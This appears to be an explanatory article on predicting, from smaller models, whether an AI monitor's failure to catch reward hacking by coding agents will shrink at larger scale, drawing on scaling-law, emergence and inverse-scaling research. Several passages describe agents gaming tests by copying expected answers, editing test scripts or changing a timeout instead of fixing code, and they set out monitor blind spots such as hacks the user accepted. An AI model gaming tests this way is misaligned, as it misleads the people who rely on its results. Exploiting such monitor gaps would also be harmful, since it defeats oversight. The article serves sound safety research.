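# Predicting from smaller models whether a monitor's failures will disappear at larger scale

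## What is being forecast, and why it is needed before training

A monitor is an AI model, or a classifier built on one, that reads another model's output or internal activations and flags misbehaviour. The other model is called the monitored model. Developers run monitors on the work of coding agents (language models that write, run and edit software with little supervision), on conversations with users, and on a model's attempts at tasks during training. Most monitors are themselves language models, so when one keeps missing one kind of misbehaviour, its developer may hope that a larger version will catch it. Training a larger version takes money and time, so the developer wants to know beforehand how likely it is to catch what the smaller one missed.

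### A monitor that misses gamed tests

A coding agent, for example, receives a programming problem and a set of tests, and passing the tests counts as success. Some agents pass without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces an environment that makes this easy. The agent works in a folder that holds the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs them. It can copy the expected answers into its solution, write a program that looks them up in the test file, or edit the script so that the tests pass. A second language model, the monitor, then reads the problem and the submitted solution and classifies the solution as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt.

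Whole coding sessions are harder to judge than finished solutions. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) assembled 517 transcripts averaging about 26 turns, 249 of them benign. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts on request and three software engineers checked them, so the hacks are realistic imitations, not ones that arose on their own. In one transcript, the agent meets the user's requirement by changing a timeout instead of making the code faster.

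The researchers read a sample of each monitor's verdicts and found the same kinds of misses repeatedly. Monitors missed hacks when the user in the transcript had accepted the result or when the agent had been open about what it was doing. They also mistook degenerate solutions for poor engineering, even when the researchers reran the analysis with a more pointed prompt. When Claude Opus 4.5 monitored transcripts one at a time, it never flagged a benign one, but it caught very few of the hacks.

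### The quantities

A monitor's miss rate is the share of misbehaviour that it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless behaviour that it flags. A monitor typically gives each transcript a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a transcript is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more misbehaviour but also flags more harmless behaviour, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

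*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested four language models as monitors on 1,577 coding cases, with thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate. Qwen3 235B missed about 33% of the hacks and DeepSeek V4 Flash about 16%, but their actual false alarm rates on those cases were 3.5% and 11.1%. Some of DeepSeek's advantage therefore comes from a looser threshold, and these figures are not enough to work out how much.

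At a fixed false alarm rate, the monitoring gap is how far a monitor's miss rate on a stated class of cases exceeds the target, which is the highest miss rate the developer will accept. A blind spot is a class of cases that a monitor systematically misses. Hacks that the user accepted are a likely example.

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that have the same architecture and, as nearly as possible, the same training data and recipe. Qwen3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash belong to different families, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size. In the forecast below, scale means model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Scale can also mean training compute, measured by the number of arithmetic operations.

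### The forecast

The forecaster has miss rates for several small monitors of one family, all measured on the same cases at the same false alarm rate. The question is what the miss rate will be at a stated larger size, on those cases and at that false alarm rate. The prompt and the way the monitor receives its material must also stay the same, because they can move the result without any change in size. When Deshpande and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts in groups instead of one at a time, its score rose from 45% to 63%. (They call the score a "Detection Rate", but it is a macro F1 score, which mixes misses with false alarms, so 63% is not the share of hacks caught.)

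Suppose there are 1,000 hacks that the user accepted, and at a 5% false alarm rate the largest existing monitor misses 400 of them, a miss rate of 40%. The target is 10%, so the gap is 30 percentage points. Before anyone trains the larger monitor, the forecaster sets a margin of 5 points, and any smaller change in the miss rate does not count.

- The gap **shrinks** if the larger monitor's miss rate is below 35%.
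- The gap **persists** if the miss rate lies between 35% and 45%.
- The gap **worsens** if the miss rate is above 45%.

The gap disappears only if the miss rate falls to 10%, so forecasting that it will disappear is a much stronger claim than forecasting that it will shrink. If a larger monitor still missed 30% of these hacks, the gap would have shrunk but not disappeared.

### What hangs on the answer

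If the gap will disappear with size, the developer can wait for the larger monitor. Otherwise, the developer can train the present monitor on the cases it misses or add a different kind of check. Gabor and colleagues used two such checks, an alarm for any edit to the test files and a set of hidden tests that the agent never saw. Hidden tests catch many programs that merely contain the answers to the visible tests, but in three cases an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 passed them with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem.

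Some monitor failures may require a different check, however large the monitor is. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task description, the agent's transcript and the reported outcome, but no records of what happened on the host machine or how the reward was produced. The model missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, so it flagged honest runs more often than hacks. *BenchShield* concludes that the transcript alone carries too little signal. A test of one model on a small sample does not quite establish this, because a better model might get more out of the same transcript. But if the evidence is not in what the monitor reads, making the monitor larger will not supply it.

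The harm from a wrong forecast depends on its direction. If the developer expects the gap to disappear and it persists, the developer will have put off the remedies and let hacks through in the meantime. There can be many of them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and found that current agents exploited them in about 57% of runs. At that rate, a monitor with a 33% miss rate would let through about 19 hacks in 100 runs, and one with a 13% miss rate about 7. These estimates are high for ordinary work because the shortcuts were planted. If the monitor's verdicts also feed into training, the monitored model is rewarded for the hacks that the monitor misses.

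The larger model is an additional cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), estimates that the computing for a current frontier training run costs about 500 million dollars and projects 1 to 10 billion dollars for the next generation. Few monitors need their own training run of that size, and a developer who is training the larger model anyway pays mainly to run it as a monitor.

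The opposite error is to expect the gap to persist when it would have disappeared. The developer then pays for labelled examples, retraining or an extra check that the larger monitor would have made unnecessary. This is usually the less harmful mistake. If the gap unexpectedly worsens, the developer may replace a working monitor with a larger one that is better on average but worse on the class that mattered. If the developer wrongly predicts that the gap will worsen, they keep the small monitor and miss whatever the larger one would have caught elsewhere.

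A rough calculation shows how much confidence waiting requires. Let $F$ be the effort of fixing the gap now, $H$ the harm from still having it once the larger monitor is in place, measured in the same units, and $p$ the probability that size alone closes it. Waiting is better only if $(1-p)H < F$. If $H$ is ten times $F$, $p$ has to exceed 90%. Harm during the wait raises this threshold, and doubt about whether the fix would work lowers it.

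### The law for average loss

Developers already make one forecast of this general kind, and it works fairly well. Its object is pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) of held-out text. For each token one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then the negative logarithm of that probability; the average over all tokens is the loss, and lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, modelled it with the formula

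$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the error due to limited model size, and the third is the error due to limited data. The researchers trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and chose $E$, $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ to match the observed losses as closely as possible.

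The exponents set how fast the returns diminish. If $a$ were 0.35, each doubling of $N$ would cut the size term by about a fifth and leave the other two terms unchanged. If all the models in a family are trained on the same amount of data, increasing size can never bring the loss below $E + B/D^b$. Predicting even the average loss of a larger model therefore requires knowing how much data it will be trained on.

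Researchers call such a formula a scaling law, though Bengio and colleagues describe these laws as empirical regularities that may break down beyond the range of experience. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling papers, reports that Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, could not recover the published law when they repeated the fit on a partial reconstruction of the formula's original data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the data well when it is fitted to all of it. When it was fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones became less accurate as the difference in compute grew. Li and colleagues find no consensus on how many orders of magnitude ahead a scaling law stays accurate, and only 13 of the 51 papers they surveyed involved training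 any model above 2 billion parameters.

### Why a smooth average does not give a smooth task

A monitor's miss rate on one class of hacks measures performance on a specific task, which can be harder to predict from smaller models than average loss. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) first drew this distinction clearly in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They argued that as models scale, loss on a broad body of text falls predictably and performance on many tasks improves on average, but performance on a specific task can change abruptly. They compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the seasonal average.

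Their explanation is that any one task is a tiny slice of what a model does. The average loss is a weighted sum over kinds of text, $L = \sum_k w_k L_k$, where $w_k$ is the share of kind $k$. Suppose that text resembling accepted hacks makes up one part in 100,000 and that the loss on it drops by 2 units between one model size and the next. The average then drops by 0.00002, which is too little to notice on the curve. A rise of 2 units would be just as hard to notice. A smooth curve for $L$ is therefore compatible with a jump, a standstill or a decline in any $L_k$ with a small weight.

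Their best-known example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Versions below 6 billion parameters answered correctly less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. A forecaster with only the versions below 6 billion would have drawn a flat line and predicted failure at every size. Gopher, a DeepMind model, showed a similar jump on a broad multiple-choice test. Its versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%.

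Ganguli and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the point, so they show that abrupt change happens but not how often. The addition results also have a thirteenfold gap in model size where the rise occurs, and a model of intermediate size might have made the rise look more gradual. Even so, a monitor's miss rate staying flat across small models is weak evidence that it will stay flat at larger scale.

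Four years later, Bengio and colleagues similarly wrote that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. They add that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are, and that nobody yet knows whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. Their example is a sharp gain in adding large numbers that appeared when people prompted models to work step by step. That gain came from the prompt, which is another reason to use the same prompt when comparing monitors of different sizes.

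### The steps of a forecast

To predict a large monitor's failures from smaller ones, a forecaster first chooses a metric, since some metrics can make steady progress look like an emergent ability, one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. The forecaster then considers the shape of the curve, which may reverse direction because some tasks show inverse scaling, where performance gets worse as models grow. The next step is to fit a curve to the small models' results, extend it to the target size, and add a range to allow for chance differences between training runs and between test sets. A forecast for a whole class of cases also has to be broken into its components, since an average can improve while a blind spot within it does not. Finally, the forecaster compares the forecast with how monitors of different sizes have performed so far and with the record of predictions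 that people committed to before training the larger model. Where no such prediction exists, the next best option is a back-test, which fits the trend to smaller models only and checks it against a larger one that already exists.

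## How the choice of metric can create or hide a sudden change

Suppose every small monitor in a family misses nearly all of one class of hacks. The monitors may be learning nothing about that class as they grow, or they may be improving in a way that the miss rate does not show. These possibilities call for different forecasts, but a forecaster cannot distinguish them using miss rates alone. Researchers have argued over the same problem since 2022, mostly using arithmetic and exam questions.

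### Abilities that appear at a certain size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extending the smaller models' trend would not have predicted it. The paper plots scaling curves, which show performance on one task against training compute or model size. For an emergent ability, the curve stays near random guessing up to some point and then rises well above it.

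One of their curves comes from an arithmetic test in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests for language models. The test mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. As with the three-digit addition described earlier, GPT-3 scores close to zero until the 13-billion-parameter version, which took about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations to train. LaMDA, a Google model family, jumps only at 68 billion parameters and about $10^{23}$ operations. Its 29-billion-parameter version took as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 and still scored near zero. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that one family's monitors will improve at the same size as another's.

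Wei and colleagues also list toxic comment classification, a task much closer to monitoring, as an ability that emerges in the 7.1-billion-parameter version of Gopher. Another of their examples shows that performance can stay flat across smaller models and then improve at larger scale. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at 175 billion parameters, and its developers named its architecture and training objective as possible reasons. Google later trained PaLM, which has the same general type of architecture, and its performance on the test rose sharply between 62 and 540 billion parameters. Similarly, a developer might blame a monitor's failure on its design when a larger model of the same design would succeed.

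These are selected examples, but Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by the shape of their curves, which gives a rough idea of how common such surprises are. They counted 67 emergent tasks, 58 that improved smoothly, 45 on which no model beat guessing, and 40 that fit none of these groups. The most useful result for forecasting is that PaLM beat guessing on 42 of the 87 tasks, just under half, on which GPT-3 and LaMDA had been near the level of guessing.

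Size does not explain the results on all 42 tasks. On 14 of them, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM already beat guessing, although it had fewer parameters and used less training compute than the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and differences in architecture may explain this. The sorting of tasks also depends on two researchers' judgement of what counts as near random. Still, the count supports the earlier point that a flat curve is weak evidence of failure at larger scale.

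### Why exact match makes steady progress look abrupt

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, objected that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to produce an answer of $L$ tokens and gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, its expected score is about

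$$p^L$$

If researchers count wrong tokens instead, the expected number is $L(1-p)$, which falls linearly as $p$ rises. The probability of the correct token is $p = e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that token, so if the loss falls smoothly as models grow, $p$ rises smoothly too. For a ten-token answer, the two metrics give these results:

| Per-token accuracy $p$ | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
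|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

As $p$ rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the model eliminates three of its five errors, but exact match rises by only 11 points. Eliminating half an error between 0.90 and 0.95 adds 25 points. A forecaster whose models all lie below $p = 0.70$ sees scores under 3% and might well conclude that the family cannot do the task. A small test makes this worse, because at $p = 0.50$ the model would average only 0.1 correct answers on 100 questions and would most likely score zero.

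Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent and use the formula as an approximation. They checked it on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scored by exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to add, delete or change to reach the correct answer, performance improved steadily. They also generated many more test questions, and even the smallest models then scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as $p^L$ predicts. However, the smooth curves are based on only four model sizes, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

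For other families they relied on published results. Of 39 metrics in BIG-Bench, only four showed any of the emergent abilities on a hand-labelled list. More than 92% of the cases came from two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the model puts the most probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics, because a metric used on more tasks will tend to have more cases of any kind. The researchers also produced an artificial jump. They trained networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly. When they counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

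Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, not that language models have none. Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this objection. They rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare overlapping stretches of text, and the jumps remained. This result is weaker evidence against the objection than it seems, because in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and ROUGE themselves drop steeply when the per-token error rises from 5% to 10%.

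Their other, better reply is that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice rather than a long string of tokens that must all be right. This part of the dispute matters most here because a monitor's verdict is also a classification.

### The same effect in a monitor

A monitor can improve for a long time without its miss rate moving much, because a hack counts as caught only if its score passes the threshold. As an idealised example, suppose a monitor's scores on harmless transcripts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores on hacks follow the same distribution shifted upwards by $d$. The larger $d$ is, the better the monitor tells hacks from harmless work. For a 1% false alarm rate the developer puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average, and the monitor catches a share of hacks equal to

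$$\Phi(d - 2.33)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$, and the miss rate is 1 minus this share. The last column of the table gives the AUC (area under the curve), another common measure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless transcript.

| $d$ | Miss rate at 1% false alarms | Miss rate at 5% false alarms | AUC |
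|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 95% | 50% |
| 1 | 91% | 74% | 76% |
| 2 | 63% | 36% | 92% |
| 3 | 25% | 9% | 98% |
| 4 | 5% | 1% | 99.8% |

$d$ increases by the same amount from each row to the next. At 1% false alarms, the step from 0 to 1 lowers the miss rate by 8 points, which a developer could dismiss. The next two steps lower it by 28 and 38 points and look like a breakthrough. The AUC instead gains 26 points on the first step and only 6 between $d = 2$ and $d = 3$, so someone who follows the AUC would think progress was slowing when the miss rate was falling fastest.

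If the normal model is roughly right, the forecaster can work backwards from the two error rates to $d$:

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{miss rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The monitor in the earlier example, with a 40% miss rate at 5% false alarms, has a $d$ of about 1.9. Reaching the 10% target requires a $d$ of about 2.9, so the gap of 30 percentage points is about one unit of $d$. If each of the last few doublings in size had added 0.25 and the trend continued, closing the gap would take four more doublings. Assuming that the trend continues is a big assumption, because $d$ may not rise steadily with size.

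The $p^L$ formula also applies to monitors when a verdict depends on several steps. To catch an agent that changed a timeout instead of making the code faster, a monitor has to detect the change, recall that the user wanted faster code, and conclude that the change only appears to meet the request. If it gets each step right half the time, it catches 12.5% of such hacks. At 70% per step it catches 34%, and at 90% it catches 73%. Other hacks leave several clues, any one of which is enough to catch them. With three independent clues, each detected half the time, the monitor misses only 12.5% of these hacks. As monitors get better at reading, their catch rate can therefore rise early on one class of hacks and late on another.

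### A lower miss rate without better discrimination

A miss rate can also fall without any improvement in the monitor. Lowering the threshold of the monitor with $d = 1$ from 2.33 to 1.28 cuts its miss rate from 91% to 61%, but it then flags 10% of harmless transcripts instead of 1%. Improving the monitor from $d = 1$ to $d = 2$ at the original false alarm rate would have cut the miss rate to 63%, so the miss rate alone is not enough to tell whether a monitor has improved or just flags more transcripts.

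This can happen even if nobody changes the threshold. Suppose the developer asks every monitor in a family for a yes-or-no verdict, or flags every transcript that scores above 5 out of 10. Models differ in how readily they flag transcripts, and the larger ones may do so more readily. They may also do so less readily, which produces the opposite error. If a small monitor has $d = 2$ and a 5% false alarm rate, it misses 36% of the hacks. A larger one with $d = 2.5$ and a 1% false alarm rate misses 43%, so the better monitor looks worse. The developer can avoid this by using harmless transcripts to set a separate threshold for each model size, so that all sizes have the same false alarm rate.

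The DeepSeek monitor described earlier missed about half as many hacks as the Qwen3 monitor, but it used a looser threshold. Under the normal model, both monitors have a $d$ of about 2.2, so the threshold could account for the whole advantage. That estimate depends on the model's assumption about the scores, and comparing the two monitors at the same false alarm rate would be a direct check.

### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

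In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that a continuous metric does not always remove the jumps on classification tasks, which suggests that the multiple-choice grade is not solely responsible for them. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, each on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, ran the copies on twelve tests, and plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so two models with equal loss performed about equally well.

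On eight of the tests, performance improved from the beginning. The other four were MMLU and C-Eval, which consist of multiple-choice exam questions, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. On these four, models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until their loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. The multiple-choice format does not explain the difference, because RACE, a reading test with a similar format, was among the eight that improved smoothly. Du and colleagues think the four tests are simply harder.

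For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with two continuous metrics. The first, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, began to rise only at the threshold, as accuracy had. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the truth, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but they argue that this was not progress on the task.

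Their example is a multiple-choice test with four options, each correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, which is half as high, though neither model uses the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model has learned something about the answers, and the models they tested reached such scores only after their loss fell below the threshold.

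This argument also applies to one of the main results from 2023. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that LaMDA's Brier score improved smoothly on four tasks where its multiple-choice grade jumped. Du and colleagues recalculated what guessing would score on those tasks and found that only the largest LaMDA model did better. They had to assume that the published scores were averages over the options, but if that is right, most of the smooth improvement came from models becoming better at guessing.

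A monitor's score can also improve without the monitor getting any better at detecting hacks. Suppose 10% of transcripts contain hacks. A monitor that gives every transcript a 50% probability of being a hack has an average squared error of 0.25. One that gives every transcript 10% has an error of 0.09, almost two thirds lower, but it still can't tell hacks from harmless transcripts. A forecaster who uses a score like this has to compare it with the score a monitor would get by always predicting the overall rate of hacks.

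Du and colleagues also reject the perplexity of the correct option, which other researchers had used to argue that progress on BIG-Bench is smooth. This perplexity falls as the model assigns the correct option a higher probability, but the probability of the wrong options may rise at the same time. Wei and colleagues saw this in 2022 on three classification tasks, where the losses on correct and incorrect answers fell together as models grew. Accuracy rose substantially only around the model size at which the two losses diverged.

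The results of Du and colleagues are good evidence against the view that a suitable continuous metric will always reveal early progress. They are weaker evidence against the claim that sudden jumps are rare, because performance climbed gradually once it began to improve. The point at which improvement begins remains hard to predict. The evidence is also limited because the researchers tried continuous metrics on only the two exam tests out of four. They scored the maths problems by exact match, so the $p^L$ effect may still explain part of the pattern in those results.

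A developer cannot reuse the loss threshold of 2.2, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens. The developer would see any threshold for a particular blind spot only after some model had crossed it. But if loss matters more than size, that model need not be large. The 1.5-billion-parameter model crossed the threshold with enough training data, so training a small monitor for longer may be a cheaper way to look for a change than training a big one.

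### The probability that goes to wrong answers

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) shares three authors with the mirage paper and returns to multiple-choice tests. It examines at what point in the scoring the connection with scale is lost. Using five model families and twelve benchmarks, it measures how closely the score on each question followed training compute.

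Accuracy on a multiple-choice question is calculated in steps, starting from the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could have written. The next step is to calculate the correct answer's share of the total probability given to the listed options. Accuracy then records whether the correct option has the largest share. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the first probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Only 40% of the questions passed that threshold when the share was used, and fewer still did with accuracy. The Brier score, which is continuous, did not restore the lost correlation, so using a continuous metric was not enough to make performance track compute.

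This is because everything calculated after the initial probability also depends on the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option 40% answers correctly if the other three get 20% each, but wrongly if one of them gets the remaining 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability of wrong options usually rises with compute too, and that it can differ by many orders of magnitude even when the correct option's probability is the same. These fluctuations do not cancel out over many questions, because a shift from one wrong option to another changes the result only if one of them is close to the correct option in probability. Predicting accuracy would therefore require predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether anyone can do that reliably.

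A monitor that chooses the most probable verdict has the same problem. If the monitor in *EvilGenie* gives "hack" a probability of 40% and its other two verdicts, "heuristic" and "legitimate attempt", 30% each, it catches the hack. If a larger version still gives "hack" 40% but gives "heuristic" 50%, it misses the hack.

When a monitor's false alarm rate is fixed, whether it catches a hack depends on how the hack's score compares with the scores of harmless transcripts. At a 1% rate, the threshold lies just below the scores of the most suspicious-looking 1% of harmless transcripts. If a larger monitor scores both hacks and those harmless transcripts one standard deviation higher, the threshold rises too and the miss rate stays the same. Forecasters therefore need to track the highest harmless scores as well as the average score on hacks. The average harmless score is a poor guide to the highest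 ones.

### What a continuous metric can and cannot rescue

The dispute is still open. In the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) conclude that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but that other discontinuities persist, for instance as two clusters of outcomes across training runs. They also think both sides have relied too much on benchmark curves, since an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the older sense used in physics. They would look for a simple mechanism inside the network that explains the ability, and they note that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have never been tested this way. Such tests may settle which abilities should be called emergent, but the developer of a monitor needs to know only whether the miss rate will fall.

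A continuous metric is most useful for that question when the miss rate is still close to 100%. If $d$ rises from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.0 across three model sizes, the miss rate at 1% false alarms falls only from 98% to 96% to 91%. The developer can extrapolate the rise in $d$ even though the miss rate has barely changed. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise recommend forecasting with continuous metrics, or with a test large enough to measure very low scores accurately.

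If $d$ is close to zero at every size, there is no hidden progress, at least by this measure. The forecaster then has somewhat more reason to predict that the gap will persist. But Du and colleagues' models also showed no progress on some tests until their loss was low enough.

The deployed monitor flags only scores above a threshold, so a hack whose score has risen from far below the threshold to just below it still gets through. The forecaster therefore has to convert the predicted $d$ back into a miss rate, which can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose the forecaster predicts a $d$ of 2.3 for the larger monitor, give or take 0.25. At 1% false alarms, the miss rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 61%. Around a $d$ of 4, the same uncertainty gives a range of only about 3% to 8%. When the miss rate is near 50%, a developer who wants to predict it to within 5 points has to predict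 $d$ to within about an eighth of a standard deviation.

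## Trends that reverse as models grow

Extrapolating $d$ from smaller monitors works only if $d$ keeps moving in the same direction as monitors grow. On some tasks, larger models do worse, which is called inverse scaling. Sometimes even larger models then do better again, which researchers call U-shaped scaling. If each larger monitor in a family misses more of some class of hacks, the developer has to guess whether the next size will continue the decline or reverse it. Much of the evidence on inverse and U-shaped scaling comes from eleven sets of unusual questions.

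### A contest to find inverse scaling

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Entrants submitted at least 300 test questions, an argument for why the task mattered, and plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. The organisers then tried the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to exclude tasks that only exploited a quirk of one model family. Across all the models, training compute ranged from about $10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ operations. Paid workers answered a sample of each winning task's questions and agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

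Eleven of the 99 submissions won third prizes. The organisers awarded no second or grand prize, partly because many entries did not show that the failure would have serious consequences in practice. They chose the winning tasks because larger models did worse on them, so the eleven tasks can't be used to estimate how often this happens. They are more useful for studying why it happens and whether it continues as models grow further.

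McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes. One is a strong prior, where something the model learned in training overrides the instructions in the prompt. In the task Memo Trap, the prompt contains an instruction to write a quotation that ends in the word "heavy", followed by the opening words "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models have memorized the proverb better and are more likely to end it with "fonder".

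Another cause is that models imitate unwanted patterns in their training text. The Modus Tollens task gives a model two statements, for example that if John has a pet, he has a dog, and that he has no dog. The model must decide whether it follows that John has no pet. It does, but people often get such questions wrong, and larger models may have learned the mistake from them. Small models scored close to 100% and larger ones close to 0%. However, the correct answer to every question is "yes", so a model that always gives the same answer scores either 100% or 0%. McKenzie and colleagues think this imbalance probably explains the extreme scores.

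Some tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that resembles the real one. NeQA inserts "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions, so the model has to pick, for example, what a beagle is *not* a type of. Small models can't handle the format, so they guess. Larger models connect "beagle" with "dog", overlook the "not", and choose "dog".

The remaining cause is misleading examples in the prompt. The Hindsight Neglect task gives the model ten example bets, each labeled as a good or bad decision. In all ten, the good bets won and the bad ones lost. In the final question, the outcome does not match the quality of the bet, so a model that has learned to judge bets by their outcomes gets it wrong.

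### The same tasks with five times the compute

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which appeared before the organisers' full report, tested PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on the eleven tasks, using the same prompts and scoring. Training the largest took about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance was U-shaped on six tasks, improved with size throughout on one, and still showed inverse scaling on four.

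OpenAI later released GPT-4, and McKenzie and colleagues received its results on five of the tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the result on a sixth, Hindsight Neglect. The table combines these findings and shows a dash where GPT-4 has no reported score.

| Task | What the model has to do | Proposed cause | PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | End a famous phrase differently | Strong prior | U-shaped, but largest below smallest | Poor |
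| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence without fixing its errors | Strong prior | U-shaped, but largest below smallest | – |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Strong prior | Inverse | – |
| Prompt Injection | Copy text without obeying commands in it | Strong prior | Inverse | – |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid inference | Unwanted imitation | U-shaped, but largest below smallest | Near-perfect |
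| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Distractor | U-shaped, but largest below smallest | – |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Distractor | Strongly U-shaped | – |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Distractor | Inverse | Mixed |
| Into the Unknown | Prefer new information to a repetition | Distractor | Inverse | Good |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Misleading examples | Strongly U-shaped | Near-perfect |
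| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after a misleading last example | Misleading examples | Improves | Near-perfect |

Trends described as "U-shaped" vary widely in how much performance recovers. McKenzie and colleagues report that the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, NeQA and Modus Tollens. On Memo Trap and NeQA, performance rose only slightly at the largest size, which could be due to chance. They describe a strong reversal on only two tasks, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect.

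Suppose a developer is choosing between four monitors whose miss rates on one class of hacks are, from smallest to largest, 30%, 60%, 70% and 55%. A forecast that the miss rate would fall from the third monitor to the largest would be correct, but the developer would still do better on this class with the smallest monitor.

The sharpest reversal was on the Hindsight Neglect task, where accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4. Someone extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a further drop. However, OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training method, and McKenzie and colleagues doubt whether it belongs to the same series as its predecessors. The result shows that a later model can overcome a worsening failure, but the improvement may not be due to size alone.

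The prompt also affected the trend. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to each prompt, the trend became U-shaped on three of the four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling, and flat on the fourth, Redefine. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, PaLM solved almost all the Modus Tollens questions at every size. A developer whose monitors get worse with size can try both changes before paying for a larger model. But McKenzie and colleagues found that adding examples made every model they tested this way worse on Sig Figs.

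### How a distractor produces a U-shape

Wei and colleagues suggest that distractors explain the U-shaped trends. Small models can do neither the distractor task nor the real one, so they answer at random. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, which gives them the wrong answer. Large models can do the real task and ignore the distractor. The researchers call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

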